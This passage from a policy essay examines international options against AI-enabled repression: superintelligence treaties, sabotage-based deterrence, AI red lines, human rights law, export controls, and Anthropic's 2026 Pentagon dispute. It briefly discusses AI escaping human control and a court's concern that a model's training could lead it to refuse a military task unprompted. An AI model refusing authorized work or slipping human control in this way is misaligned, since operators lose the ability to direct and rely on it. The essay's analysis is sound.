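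None of this governs how a state treats its own people. Scher and colleagues list mass surveillance and police-state oppression among the risks of AI, but the treaty leaves existing models in use, so the kinds of surveillance that police already practise would continue. The treaty would still give the victims of repression some protection, because it would stop the development of more capable models while it held. The most extreme tools Amodei describes, such as the virtual Bismarck or an AI that could brainwash most of a population, depend on such models.

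The treaty might even help governments watch people, since it requires them to track chips and the researchers who could break the rules. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the present course is more dangerous, because perhaps one to ten people would control any superintelligence that obeyed orders. They propose limiting abuse by defining the new powers narrowly, sharing control among countries and being open about what inspectors do. Their argument is convincing only to people who believe superintelligence may be close, since anyone who thinks it is far off would be accepting a new surveillance system to guard against a remote danger.

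Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a form of deterrence that doesn't need a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the AI data company Scale AI when they wrote. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tries to build AI that would let it dominate everyone else, its rivals cannot safely wait to see whether it succeeds, so they sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and, if those fail, perhaps bombing the data centres. Because each side knows this, neither tries to build such AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already roughly in this position.

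Unlike Amodei's, the transfer controls that Hendrycks and colleagues propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* are mainly meant to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips somewhat as they track enriched uranium. China could support such controls for its own reasons, as the Soviet Union supported limits on the spread of nuclear weapons.

If this kind of deterrence worked, it would make Caplan's totalitarian world government less likely, because no state could get far enough ahead to conquer the rest. But it would not protect people from their own governments, since no rival would bomb a data centre to stop the police from using it to search for dissidents. The likely result is the divided world that Amodei takes from Orwell, or at least a world in which nothing outside a repressive state would prevent its repression.

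The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* has the broadest support of any of these proposals. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, two non-profits, launched it at the United Nations in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Maria Ressa, several leading Chinese computer scientists, and Hendrycks. It calls for an international agreement, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers suggest more modest steps by that date, either a UN resolution inviting negotiations or the start of negotiations among a group of willing states.

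The organisers give a ban on AI for social scoring and mass surveillance as one possible red line, but they don't endorse any particular line. They also held six workshops on what governments might agree to forbid. The same six areas came up each time:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over AI
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
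- mass manipulation
- children's safety

Two of Amodei's four tools appear there, as autonomous weapons and mass manipulation. Surveillance is missing, although governments already use it more than the other three.

The officials whom the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists as taking part came from the European Union, Britain, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada, Denmark and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. Most of those governments are democratic. The organisers describe red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree, which may explain the omission of a surveillance ban better than Chinese opposition does. Governments all fear an engineered plague, but few see their own police as a threat, and most want to keep some of the powers that a surveillance ban would have to define.

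### Membership against content

The more governments an agreement includes, the less it can require of them. A coalition of democracies can ban AI-powered repression because its members would give up relatively little, but for the same reason the ban would have the least effect in the countries where the danger is greatest. China's leaders would almost certainly refuse to give up their surveillance system in exchange for chips that their own industry is learning to make.

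The coalition might have more effect on the weak democracies and smaller autocracies that buy surveillance AI from both Chinese and American sellers. A government that wanted the coalition's chips to build its economy would have to think harder before using Chinese cameras to pursue its critics. The coalition would probably do the most good in these countries if it enforced its rule, and Amodei's plan to admit less like-minded countries gradually suits them. But O'Keefe points out that any such scheme will compete with Chinese offers of technology that come with fewer conditions.

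A pact with China can include the most important government, but only on dangers that the government also fears, so proposals for one leave out repression. The halt to more powerful AI proposed by Scher and colleagues would limit future repression without mentioning it, but it would not require officials in Xinjiang to change what they do now.

Democracies might form a coalition against repression and separately agree with China to halt the most dangerous research. During the Cold War, the United States signed arms treaties with the Soviet Union while refusing to sell it advanced technology. Combining the two is harder with AI because both agreements would control the same chips. The draft treaty allows only its parties to own large numbers of advanced chips, which makes legal access a reward for joining. If a coalition refused to sell chips to China, the treaty's co-leader, China would have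 less reason to join, though it might still do so out of fear of superintelligence.

O'Keefe warns that if China succeeds in building its own chip industry, a framework based on exclusion would be seriously weakened unless it admitted China. Democracies would then have less to offer in return for a promise about repression. That is a reason to try to bargain while the controls still hurt. Amodei instead concludes that democracies should use that time to get ahead.

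### Objections to the coalition

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues, and that democracies need drones and cyber defences. But he calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks what the lead would be in, since one country may have the best model while another has better robots or uses AI in more of its factories. A higher test score is also not enough to produce drones, which require minerals, energy, factories and trained engineers. Bauschard wants to see a specific capability that one side could use and the other could not counter, and that would outlast the next model release. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, likewise observes in *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* that neither governments nor companies have a clear idea of what winning would look like.

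Bauschard was answering *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a later essay in which Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, but the coalition rests on the same premise. Amodei's best reply is that if each generation of AI helps to design the next, a small lead could grow until nobody can catch up. The leader could then use its AI to improve drones and factories as well. In the June essay, Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. This illustration assumes a far larger gap than the six months that Scher and colleagues estimated. Nobody has shown that a lead of months would become a lead of years, or how quickly better software would turn into military power, but by the time there is proof it could be too late to respond. The coalition is therefore a precaution against an unproven risk,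 and the case for it depends heavily on its drawbacks.

Bauschard also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that advanced AI might escape human control but assuming, when he discusses China, that it will obey the Chinese state. The two fears are compatible, since a government might control its AI or fail to, and either would be bad. But fear of China is a reason to develop AI faster, which conflicts with slowing down to avoid losing control. Amodei hopes to address both fears by slowing China down and using the extra time for safety work. This plan succeeds only if the leading companies actually use the time that way.

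A more basic objection is that an autocracy may be no threat to its neighbours. Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* argues that authoritarianism concerns how a country runs its own affairs, and that Americans should ask instead whether China is aggressive. This is a fair criticism of the military case for denying China chips, because harsh rule at home is poor evidence of plans for conquest. It is a much weaker criticism of a norm against repression, which exists to protect the people inside the country. Amodei says that Chinese people are the most likely victims. He tends to combine the two cases, but they need different evidence. The military case requires showing that the chips would help China threaten other countries, while the human rights case requires showing that withholding them would make Chinese police less effective.

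The coalition might also provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent. *Current Affairs* faults Amodei for ignoring the *security dilemma*, in which one state arms to protect itself, its rival takes this as a threat and arms too, and both end up less safe. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine *Foreign Policy*, warning that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or American AI projects if they thought American companies were close to human-level AI. An overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it had to act before it was too late. MacCarthy, in *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*, proposes starting with talks in which the two governments simply exchange information about AI risks and how to test for them.

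Supporters reply that the contest exists whether or not democracies organise for it. In *The Tech High Ground*, Sullivan (2026), who was President Biden's national security adviser, calls technology the central front in the rivalry between the United States and China. Amodei adds that if democracies stopped, autocracies would keep going, because nobody can make them stop. Both points may be true, but they are arguments against quitting, which few critics propose. China would be most alarmed by the coalition's aim, which Amodei describes as achieving "predominance" and containing autocracies. A coalition that sought only to keep up would be less frightening, but it would also have less power to stop anyone from abusing AI, which is part of the coalition's purpose.

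Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar argument about any bid for an AI monopoly. They write that its supporters assume rivals will accept permanent inferiority when they could act to prevent it. They were criticising a secret national project modelled on the Manhattan Project. A coalition of democracies is broader and more open, but that may not matter to a rival it aims to contain.

If the coalition succeeded anyway, it would hold more power than any alliance in history, and people outside it would have to trust its members to use that power well. Amodei recognises this danger and compares democracies armed with AI to an immune system, which can turn on the body it protects. He mainly fears that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Most of his remedies are limits that each democracy would place on itself, and these would protect its own citizens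 more than foreigners.

Power would also be unequal inside the coalition. O'Keefe thought that members might want formal procedures to check the "unilateral impulses" of the strongest. The chip supply chain already provides some check, because it runs through several countries and no member can control it alone. Frontier models provide less of one. In June 2026, the same month Amodei published his coalition plan, the White House banned the foreign use of Anthropic's latest models. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Will Be Powered by AI* (2026) reported that the ban covered even Anthropic's own employees who were not American citizens. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, according to Lawfare, but allied governments had seen that Washington could cut off their access unilaterally.

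## Which existing rules restrict AI repression and the sale of its tools?

International law already forbids much of the surveillance that a norm against AI-enabled totalitarianism would target. But China has not ratified the main treaty, and the newer agreements on AI either are not binding or exclude national security. Governments sometimes enforce their rules on selling surveillance tools, mostly against Western and Israeli companies, but a buyer who is turned away can often go to a Chinese seller.

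### Privacy and free expression

The main treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which took effect in 1976. More than 170 states have joined it, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. Article 17 prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with a person's privacy, home or correspondence. Article 19 protects free expression, which a government may restrict only by law and only where necessary for purposes such as national security or public order.

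The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, reads both articles strictly. It said in 1988 that surveillance can be arbitrary even if national law permits it, and that an authority must decide on interceptions case by case. A program that reads everybody's messages would fail this test, because nobody decides whose messages to read. Article 19 also protects the right to hold opinions, and the committee allows no exceptions to that right, even in an emergency. The police would violate it if they used Amodei's imagined model to find and arrest people who privately disagreed with the government.

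Enforcement is much weaker. The committee hears complaints from individuals only against states that have accepted a separate protocol, and neither China nor the United States has accepted it. The committee also cannot compel states to follow its conclusions.

China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it, so China is obliged only to avoid defeating the covenant's purpose. The covenant does apply in Hong Kong, because Britain extended it there before the handover. In 2022 the committee called for the repeal of Hong Kong's national security law. The authorities kept the law and passed a second one in 2024.

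Myanmar has not signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, so the covenant does not bind its army as a treaty. Human Rights Myanmar's *Myanmar's repressive use of AI to counter "terrorism"* (2025) lists the covenant articles that each of the army's surveillance systems would breach. These systems include hotel guest lists, registers of SIM cards and a database that links them to camera footage. The group reports that the army used this technology to arrest at least 1,657 people between March and May 2025. Much of the paper's table describes what AI could do with the data, so it is hard to tell how much AI contributed to the arrests.

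### Rules written for AI

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (2021) is the closest thing to a global rule against AI repression. It states that governments and companies should not use AI systems "for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". All 193 UNESCO members at the time adopted it, including China. The United States, which was not a member then, rejoined in 2023 but announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

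The recommendation is not binding, and it does not define mass surveillance, so a government can describe its cameras as ordinary policing. Chinese police were already running the Xinjiang platform when China adopted the recommendation. It is mainly useful in argument, because critics can hold China to words that its diplomats accepted.

The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Its members negotiated the treaty with several other countries. The treaty requires each party to ensure that AI is used in line with human rights and does not undermine democratic institutions. It contains no list of banned uses, but each party is to consider whether it needs to ban any.

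The treaty also leaves out the agencies most likely to run a surveillance state. A party does not have to apply it to activities that protect its national security, although those activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic processes. The treaty does not cover national defence at all.

The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, it had 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Israel, but only the European Union, which is not a Council member, had ratified it. China has not signed it.

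The EU's AI Act is the strictest of these rules. Its Article 5 bans several practices outright, and the bans have applied since February 2025. The ones closest to political repression are:

- scoring people on their behaviour or character in ways that lead to unjustified or unrelated harm
- predicting that someone will commit a crime based only on a profile of them
- collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or camera footage to build a recognition database
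- inferring political opinions, religion or race from biometric data such as faces
- live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as the search for a terrorist or a missing person
- manipulating people with hidden or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm

A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether its own public authorities can be fined.

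IPS's *AI Governance*, a commentary by Samuel King of the campaign group CIVICUS, criticises some of the exceptions. The EU bans emotion recognition in schools and workplaces but lets police and border guards use it. The Act also exempts systems used only for national security. A more important gap for Amodei's example is that Article 5 does not mention the reading of private messages, so Europe's privacy laws would mostly govern an AI system that did this. The Act regulates what companies sell and use within the EU, so a European company can still build a prohibited system for export.

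In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to establish a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, over American opposition. The panel will summarise research without recommending policies, and the dialogue gives governments a place to talk. Both are limited to non-military AI, and neither can investigate a government's use of AI or order it to stop. At best they could help governments agree on what to ban.

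### Could mass surveillance be a crime against humanity?

Whether officials could be prosecuted for mass surveillance, as Amodei suggests, depends on the definition of a crime against humanity. The standard definition is in Article 7 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). A prosecutor must prove that someone committed one of eleven listed acts, such as murder, unlawful imprisonment, torture or persecution. The act must have been part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians that followed a state's or organisation's policy, and the accused must have known about the attack.

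Suppose a government has an AI model read every private message in the country, and the model flags 50,000 people as disloyal. They lose their government jobs and can no longer buy train tickets. Everyone else learns to keep quiet, so the police detain only about a dozen people a year.

| What a prosecutor must prove | The invented state | Xinjiang |
|---|---|---|
| An attack on civilians, made up of repeated listed acts | Doubtful | Very likely |
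| The attack is widespread or systematic | Yes, if there is an attack | Very likely |
| A state policy | Yes, if there is an attack | Very likely |
| A listed act | Perhaps persecution, or a few unlawful imprisonments | Imprisonment, and probably torture and persecution |
| Knowledge of the attack | Easy for senior officials | Likely for senior officials |

An attack need not involve weapons or war. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (2025) accepts that an attack could in principle consist entirely of digital conduct, though the Office thinks a mixture of digital and physical acts is more likely to qualify. Article 7 defines an attack as the repeated commission of listed acts. Surveillance is not one of them, so reading messages counts as an attack only if it also amounts to a listed act.

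AI would make some of the other elements easier to prove. "Widespread" refers mainly to the number of victims and "systematic" to organisation. A program that applies the same instructions to everyone fits both. The software and the contracts for it would also be good evidence of a policy.

Persecution is the best candidate among the listed acts. It means severely depriving people of fundamental rights because of their group's identity, which can be political, ethnic or religious, among other things. The draft policy includes privacy and free expression among those rights. It gives the example of an ethnic and religious group persecuted partly through electronic surveillance "of every aspect of their daily lives". Under the draft policy, surveillance can count as persecution even if it is legal in the country concerned.

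But our invented government reads everybody's messages. Because this surveillance doesn't single out any group, it looks less like persecution than targeted surveillance would. A prosecutor would have a stronger case arguing that the government punished the 50,000 people as political opponents. The court would then have to decide whether losing a job and the right to travel was severe enough to count as persecution.

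Persecution must also be connected to another listed act or another crime that the ICC can try. The Office thinks it is enough to link the persecution as a whole to at least one such act, so the dozen detentions might support a case about all 50,000 people. If the government detained nobody and only restricted access to jobs and train tickets, it would have a strong defence. This gap is serious because AI could make this quieter kind of repression more practical.

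The list ends with "other inhumane acts" that intentionally cause great suffering or serious injury to physical or mental health. The draft policy suggests that hacking and publishing people's most sensitive medical records might qualify. Constant fear of being watched could be just as harmful, but a prosecutor would have to prove that the surveillance seriously harmed particular people and was comparable in gravity to the other listed crimes.

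So a case against the invented state is possible but weak. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) reports that the ICC prosecutor issued the final policy in December 2025. The policy does not change the definition, and CADE's *International Criminal Court issues policy clarifying treatment of cyber-enabled crimes* notes that it doesn't expand the court's jurisdiction either.

Amodei's list also includes propaganda and autonomous weapons. Article 7 does not list propaganda, however persuasive, and it would usually be criminal only if it helped bring about another crime or incited genocide. Using autonomous weapons to kill civilians on a large scale is already murder or extermination under Article 7, whether or not a person chose each target. A new rule would therefore add most for surveillance and propaganda, which fit the present definition worst.

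### Xinjiang and the Human Rights Council

Xinjiang is a much easier case because the authorities went beyond surveillance. The UN human rights office published its assessment on 31 August 2022, drawing on Chinese laws, leaked documents, satellite images and interviews with 40 former residents, 26 of whom said they had been detained or had worked in the camps. The office found that China had detained Uyghurs and other Muslims arbitrarily and in a discriminatory way, and that allegations of torture were credible. It concluded that the detentions "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity".

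The platform helped officials choose people to detain, so a prosecution could use it as evidence of how they carried out the policy. The surveillance was also part of the wider deprivation of rights that could amount to persecution, and the detentions would easily meet the requirement that persecution be connected to another crime.

China says that it closed the camps in 2019, although many people had by then received long prison sentences. If a government released its prisoners but kept watching everyone, its conduct would be more like that of the invented state. Officials would remain liable for the earlier detentions but would be harder to prosecute for what they did afterwards.

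China rejected the assessment as disinformation. In October 2022 Western governments asked the UN Human Rights Council to debate it, without asking the council to condemn China or open an investigation. The council refused by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions. Pakistan, Indonesia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, all with Muslim majorities, voted against the debate, and India, Brazil and Ukraine abstained. The vote suggests that many governments would be reluctant to confront China over a new norm, even if they had no objection to the norm itself.

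### Which court could hear a case?

The ICC can normally act only if a crime took place in a member state or if a member's citizen committed it. China is not a member. The UN Security Council can refer other cases to the court, but China could veto a referral.

Exiled Uyghurs tried to get around this by arguing that Chinese officials had forced people back to China from Tajikistan and Cambodia, both members. The prosecutor declined to open an investigation in 2020. A similar argument worked for the Rohingya minority in Myanmar. Myanmar is not a member either, but its army drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya into Bangladesh, which is a member. The court held that it has jurisdiction if part of a crime happens on a member's territory.

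Digital repression might cross borders more often. Under the draft policy, a cyber operation takes place both where it begins and where it is completed. If officers in a non-member state broke into the phones of exiles in Germany as part of a campaign of persecution, the ICC could arguably hear the case. The Office also gives cloud computing as an example of conduct that might occur in several countries at once. A government that rented chips abroad to run its surveillance might therefore bring part of the crime within the court's reach, if the data centre was in a member state. Data that only passed through a member's cables would not be enough.

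The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states rather than prosecuting individuals. No treaty gives it general authority over crimes against humanity, and China has not accepted its jurisdiction under the Genocide Convention.

National courts are a more realistic option, because many countries allow prosecutions for crimes against humanity committed abroad. In 2022 a German court sentenced a former Syrian intelligence officer, Anwar Raslan, to life in prison for such crimes. Germany could arrest Raslan because he had moved there, but most officials who run a surveillance state stay in their own country. An Argentine appeal court revived a complaint by Uyghur groups in 2024, but Argentina has no way to arrest anyone in China.

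Suppliers are easier to reach through criminal law. Just Security's *Securing Justice for Cyber-Enabled International Crimes* notes that criminal responsibility can extend to people who purposefully facilitate a crime, and warns technology companies about complicity. Such cases can be slow. Amesys sold internet surveillance equipment to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya in 2007, but French judges did not place executives of the company under formal investigation for complicity in torture until 2021.

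### The planned convention

The United Nations plans to negotiate a separate treaty on crimes against humanity. The General Assembly approved the process in December 2024, and a preparatory committee met in January 2026. Governments then had until 30 April to propose changes to a draft by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The committee will meet again from 12 to 15 April 2027, according to the UN's *Preparatory Committee* page. The negotiating conference will take place in 2028 and 2029, so the treaty will not bind any state for years.

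The draft treaty on crimes against humanity would require each member to outlaw these crimes and to prosecute or hand over suspects found on its territory. According to the American Branch of the International Law Association (ABILA), the draft uses the Rome Statute's definition with three changes. None of them adds surveillance. Just Security's *The Crimes Against Humanity Treaty Advances with First Preparatory Committee* (2026) lists the new crimes that governments discussed in January, including gender apartheid, forced marriage, starvation and environmental harm. The list does not include AI repression.

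Canada wants to delete the requirement that persecution be connected to another listed act, and ABILA supports the change. Both argue that customary international law has no such requirement. Without it, a government that punished its opponents only by taking away their jobs and their freedom to travel would lose its best defence. The prosecutor would still have to show that the punishment was severe and directed at a group, so universal surveillance alone would probably remain outside the definition. But for anyone who wants to make AI repression an international crime, this small deletion is a more practical goal than a new clause about AI.

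At the January meeting, by contrast, China's envoy Sun Lei opposed copying the Rome Statute's definition of crimes against humanity, because more than a third of UN members have not joined that treaty. Viet Nam News' *Combating crimes against humanity must comply with UN Charter, int'l law* (2026) reports that Sun also asked for more emphasis on non-interference and on state officials' immunity from prosecution. Opinio Juris' *Widening the Crime, Narrowing the Machinery* (2026) reports that China later proposed new articles on sovereignty and on limits to jurisdiction. Immunity would be especially damaging in cases of AI repression, because the people who order mass surveillance are usually state officials.

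Other governments want stronger enforcement. The Nordic countries propose a committee of 18 experts that could conduct confidential inquiries and take a case to the General Assembly. Nine states led by Belgium would give the International Court of Justice compulsory jurisdiction over disputes. Pezzano (2026), in *The Collective Dimension of the Obligation to Prevent Crimes against Humanity*, describes several proposals that would weaken the duty to prevent these crimes. China, Iran and Russia would tie this duty to national law, and Iran would replace the duty to cooperate with other states with a provision that states "may consider" doing so.

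Russia has also suggested criminalising "unilateral coercive measures", its usual term for Western sanctions. The term might also cover some export controls, in which case such a treaty could make it an offence to refuse to sell a government the tools of repression.

Most governments seem to support the treaty. Just Security counted 127 statements at a UN meeting in October 2025, and only ten opposed it. If the rules of procedure allow a vote, a large majority could adopt a strong text, but it could not make China join. The ban on crimes against humanity already binds every state under customary law, but no court could apply it to Chinese officials without China's cooperation.

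### American blacklists

The United States has restricted some sales to Chinese police since 1989, when Congress responded to the Tiananmen killings by suspending exports of crime-control equipment such as fingerprinting gear. The ban left out much ordinary computing equipment. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that American companies had since sold billions of dollars' worth of technology to Chinese police and other government bodies.

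The main American tool today is the Entity List. Once the Commerce Department puts a foreign organisation on it, sellers need an export licence to supply that organisation with American goods or technology, even from a third country. In October 2019 the department listed 28 Chinese organisations for their part in repression in Xinjiang. They included the region's police and eight companies, such as the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the facial-recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii. The department added more organisations in later years.

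The listing punishes these companies by making parts harder to get, but it doesn't stop them from selling their own products to anyone. Hikvision's annual revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to more than 92 billion in 2024. The listing may have had a narrower effect in Xinjiang. The Financial Times reported in December 2024 that Hikvision had withdrawn five subsidiaries from contracts there, after the United States listed them in 2023. The withdrawal may still have left the cameras with the police.

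Companies that depend more on Western business have more to lose from export restrictions. In February 2024 the Commerce Department added Sandvine, a Canadian-founded company whose network equipment Egypt had used for censorship and surveillance, to its Entity List. Sandvine changed its management, left 32 countries and planned to leave another 24, and the department removed it from the list that October. The listing changed the company's behaviour because it hurt Sandvine's business and there was a clear way to get it lifted.

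The United States has also blacklisted makers of spyware, software that secretly takes over a phone. It listed the Israeli company NSO Group in 2021 and later imposed financial sanctions on people and companies linked to Intellexa, a rival group. But the policy depends on who is in office. In December 2025 the Treasury lifted its sanctions on three of those people.

### European and multilateral controls

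The EU's rules on dual-use exports, rewritten in 2021, include a rare binding transfer control aimed directly at repression. Exporters now need a licence for cyber-surveillance products that are not on the control list if their government tells them the products may be intended for internal repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter who learns of such a danger must report it.

The clause covers only products specially designed for covert surveillance. Spyware clearly qualifies, but facial-recognition cameras may not, because police often install them openly. Under the European Commission's 2024 guidance, facial recognition can be covered, but only in some circumstances, such as when it is used to analyse stored video. Each member country also makes its own decisions on exports, and some have approved them readily. In 2017, before the new rules, a group of European newspapers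 found that governments had approved more than 300 exports of surveillance technology since 2014 and refused only 14.

Prosecutions are rare. In 2023 prosecutors in Munich charged four former managers of FinFisher, a German spyware company that had already gone bankrupt, with selling its product to Turkey's intelligence service without a licence.

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that keeps a common list of weapons and dual-use goods subject to export controls. Members added phone-interception equipment to the list in 2012, and systems for operating spyware and monitoring internet traffic in 2013. Each member makes its own licensing decisions, so the arrangement has no power to block a sale or punish anyone. National authorities sometimes act on the list, as Italy did in 2016 when it revoked the spyware company Hacking Team's general export licence.

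China and Israel are outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, although Israel follows its control lists. Russia is a member and can block changes because the group decides by consensus. The lists don't cover ordinary facial-recognition systems, so China could keep exporting them even if it joined.

Two newer agreements are voluntary. The United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway launched the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative in 2021. About two dozen governments have since endorsed its code of conduct, which commits them to consider human rights when they license exports that could be used for repression. Members share no common list of banned buyers, and no body checks what they approve, so it is hard to tell whether the code has stopped any sales.

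Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to address spyware and other commercial hacking tools. More than 20 governments support its code of practice, published in April 2025. The code recommends that they control exports, supervise their own use of these tools and consider penalties for companies that enable abuse. It doesn't ban spyware or create penalties of its own. Neither China nor Israel, home to several leading spyware companies, endorsed the code at its launch.

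### When China is the seller

All of these controls work only if the seller needs something from the countries that impose them. Human Rights Myanmar names Huawei, Hikvision and Dahua as suppliers of the cameras Myanmar's army uses. The United States had put all three on the Entity List before the 2021 coup. The group also names Geedge Networks, a Chinese company whose equipment helps the army inspect internet traffic and block tools for evading censorship. Western controls often don't apply when a Chinese company sells Chinese equipment, although Human Rights Myanmar blames suppliers for "bypassing weak and outdated export controls".

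China's export control law lets the government restrict dual-use goods to protect national security or meet international obligations, but it doesn't require officials to consider whether a buyer will use the goods for repression. Officials would also find it awkward to refuse to sell foreign police the same tools that Chinese police use every day.

Western controls can still deprive Chinese companies of parts and keep the best Western spyware from at least some governments. They are least useful for cameras and facial recognition, which Chinese companies make well and sell widely. Beraja and colleagues counted almost as many international deals from the United States as from China, so American restraint could affect a large share of the trade. But it would reduce repression only if buyers could not get something similar from a Chinese company.

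Importing countries can also put pressure on surveillance companies by restricting what they buy from them. Since 2022 American regulators have refused to approve new Hikvision and Dahua equipment for public safety and other security uses, because they feared it could threaten American security, regardless of which other governments the companies supplied. Hikvision could not regain that market simply by dropping its repressive customers, as Sandvine did to get off the Entity List. A ban on imports from companies that supply repressive governments would give Chinese companies a reason to refuse some sales, though many would find the Chinese police the hardest customer to give up.

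## Do democracies keep the rule they would ask of others?

Amodei wants democracies to accept limits on AI at home first, to set a precedent for a taboo abroad. That has proved hard in the United States, where the government punished Anthropic in 2026 for insisting on two such limits. American law also permits a good deal of mass surveillance, and the government has approved sales of advanced chips to monarchies that imprison people for what they post online.

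### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not see how the military used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

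In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a *supply chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

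Amodei refused two days later, and *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) gave different reasons for the two uses. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might be critical to national defence, but argued that current models were too unreliable to run them. The limit on weapons could therefore lapse as the technology improves, and only the limit on surveillance resembles a taboo. Even that limit protects only Americans, since Amodei supports using AI for lawful intelligence work abroad.

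Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. On the Pentagon's account, the dispute was about who sets the limits. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, said in a court declaration that Anthropic had suggested the military could call it in real time to ask for an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may decline the government's business but should not keep control over lawful military uses of a critical product.

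There is a good democratic argument for "all lawful uses", since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. However, the phrase protects people only as far as the law does, and Anthropic complained that the law had not caught up with AI.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth also banned military contractors from doing any business with the company, even outside defence. The formal designation that followed was narrower. Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department.

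Hegseth had relied on two laws, so two courts heard the case, and they disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also pointed out that officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company, Michael told Amodei by email that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

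A federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the designation under the other law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the possibility that an overly constrained model could shut down during a military operation. The evidence before Lin was that Anthropic cannot alter or switch off a model once the military has it. But the majority's concern had some basis, because a model's training might still lead it to refuse a task without anyone at the company intervening.

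Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The military had already stopped using Claude by 5 October, according to a BBC report relayed by the Korean outlet iNews24, and had expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI.

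Neither case will settle whether the government may use AI to watch Americans. Lin held that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would protect the company from punishment but would not protect anyone from surveillance. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's view that the dispute is about whether American companies risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. That matters for a norm because companies will be slower to object if doing so could cost them billions.

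OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In March it said it had added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses commercially bought data. If the Pentagon honours that clause, it will have accepted much of what Anthropic wanted on surveillance. But "intentional" is open to interpretation, and Amodei told his staff that the safeguards OpenAI had announced were "safety theater". Outsiders can't easily check the terms of such agreements. The Intercept had to sue to obtain the military contracts with four AI companies that Biddle (2026) drew on in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

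### What American law allows

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches and usually requires police to get a warrant, but two gaps in this protection matter most for AI.

One gap in US law concerns public places, where courts have traditionally held that police do not search anyone by observing what any passer-by could see or hear. Amodei suggests in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the government could probably record every public conversation without violating the Constitution, and that AI could then transcribe and connect them all. This may overstate the gap for speech, because the federal Wiretap Act can protect even an outdoor conversation if the speakers reasonably expect that nobody is recording it.

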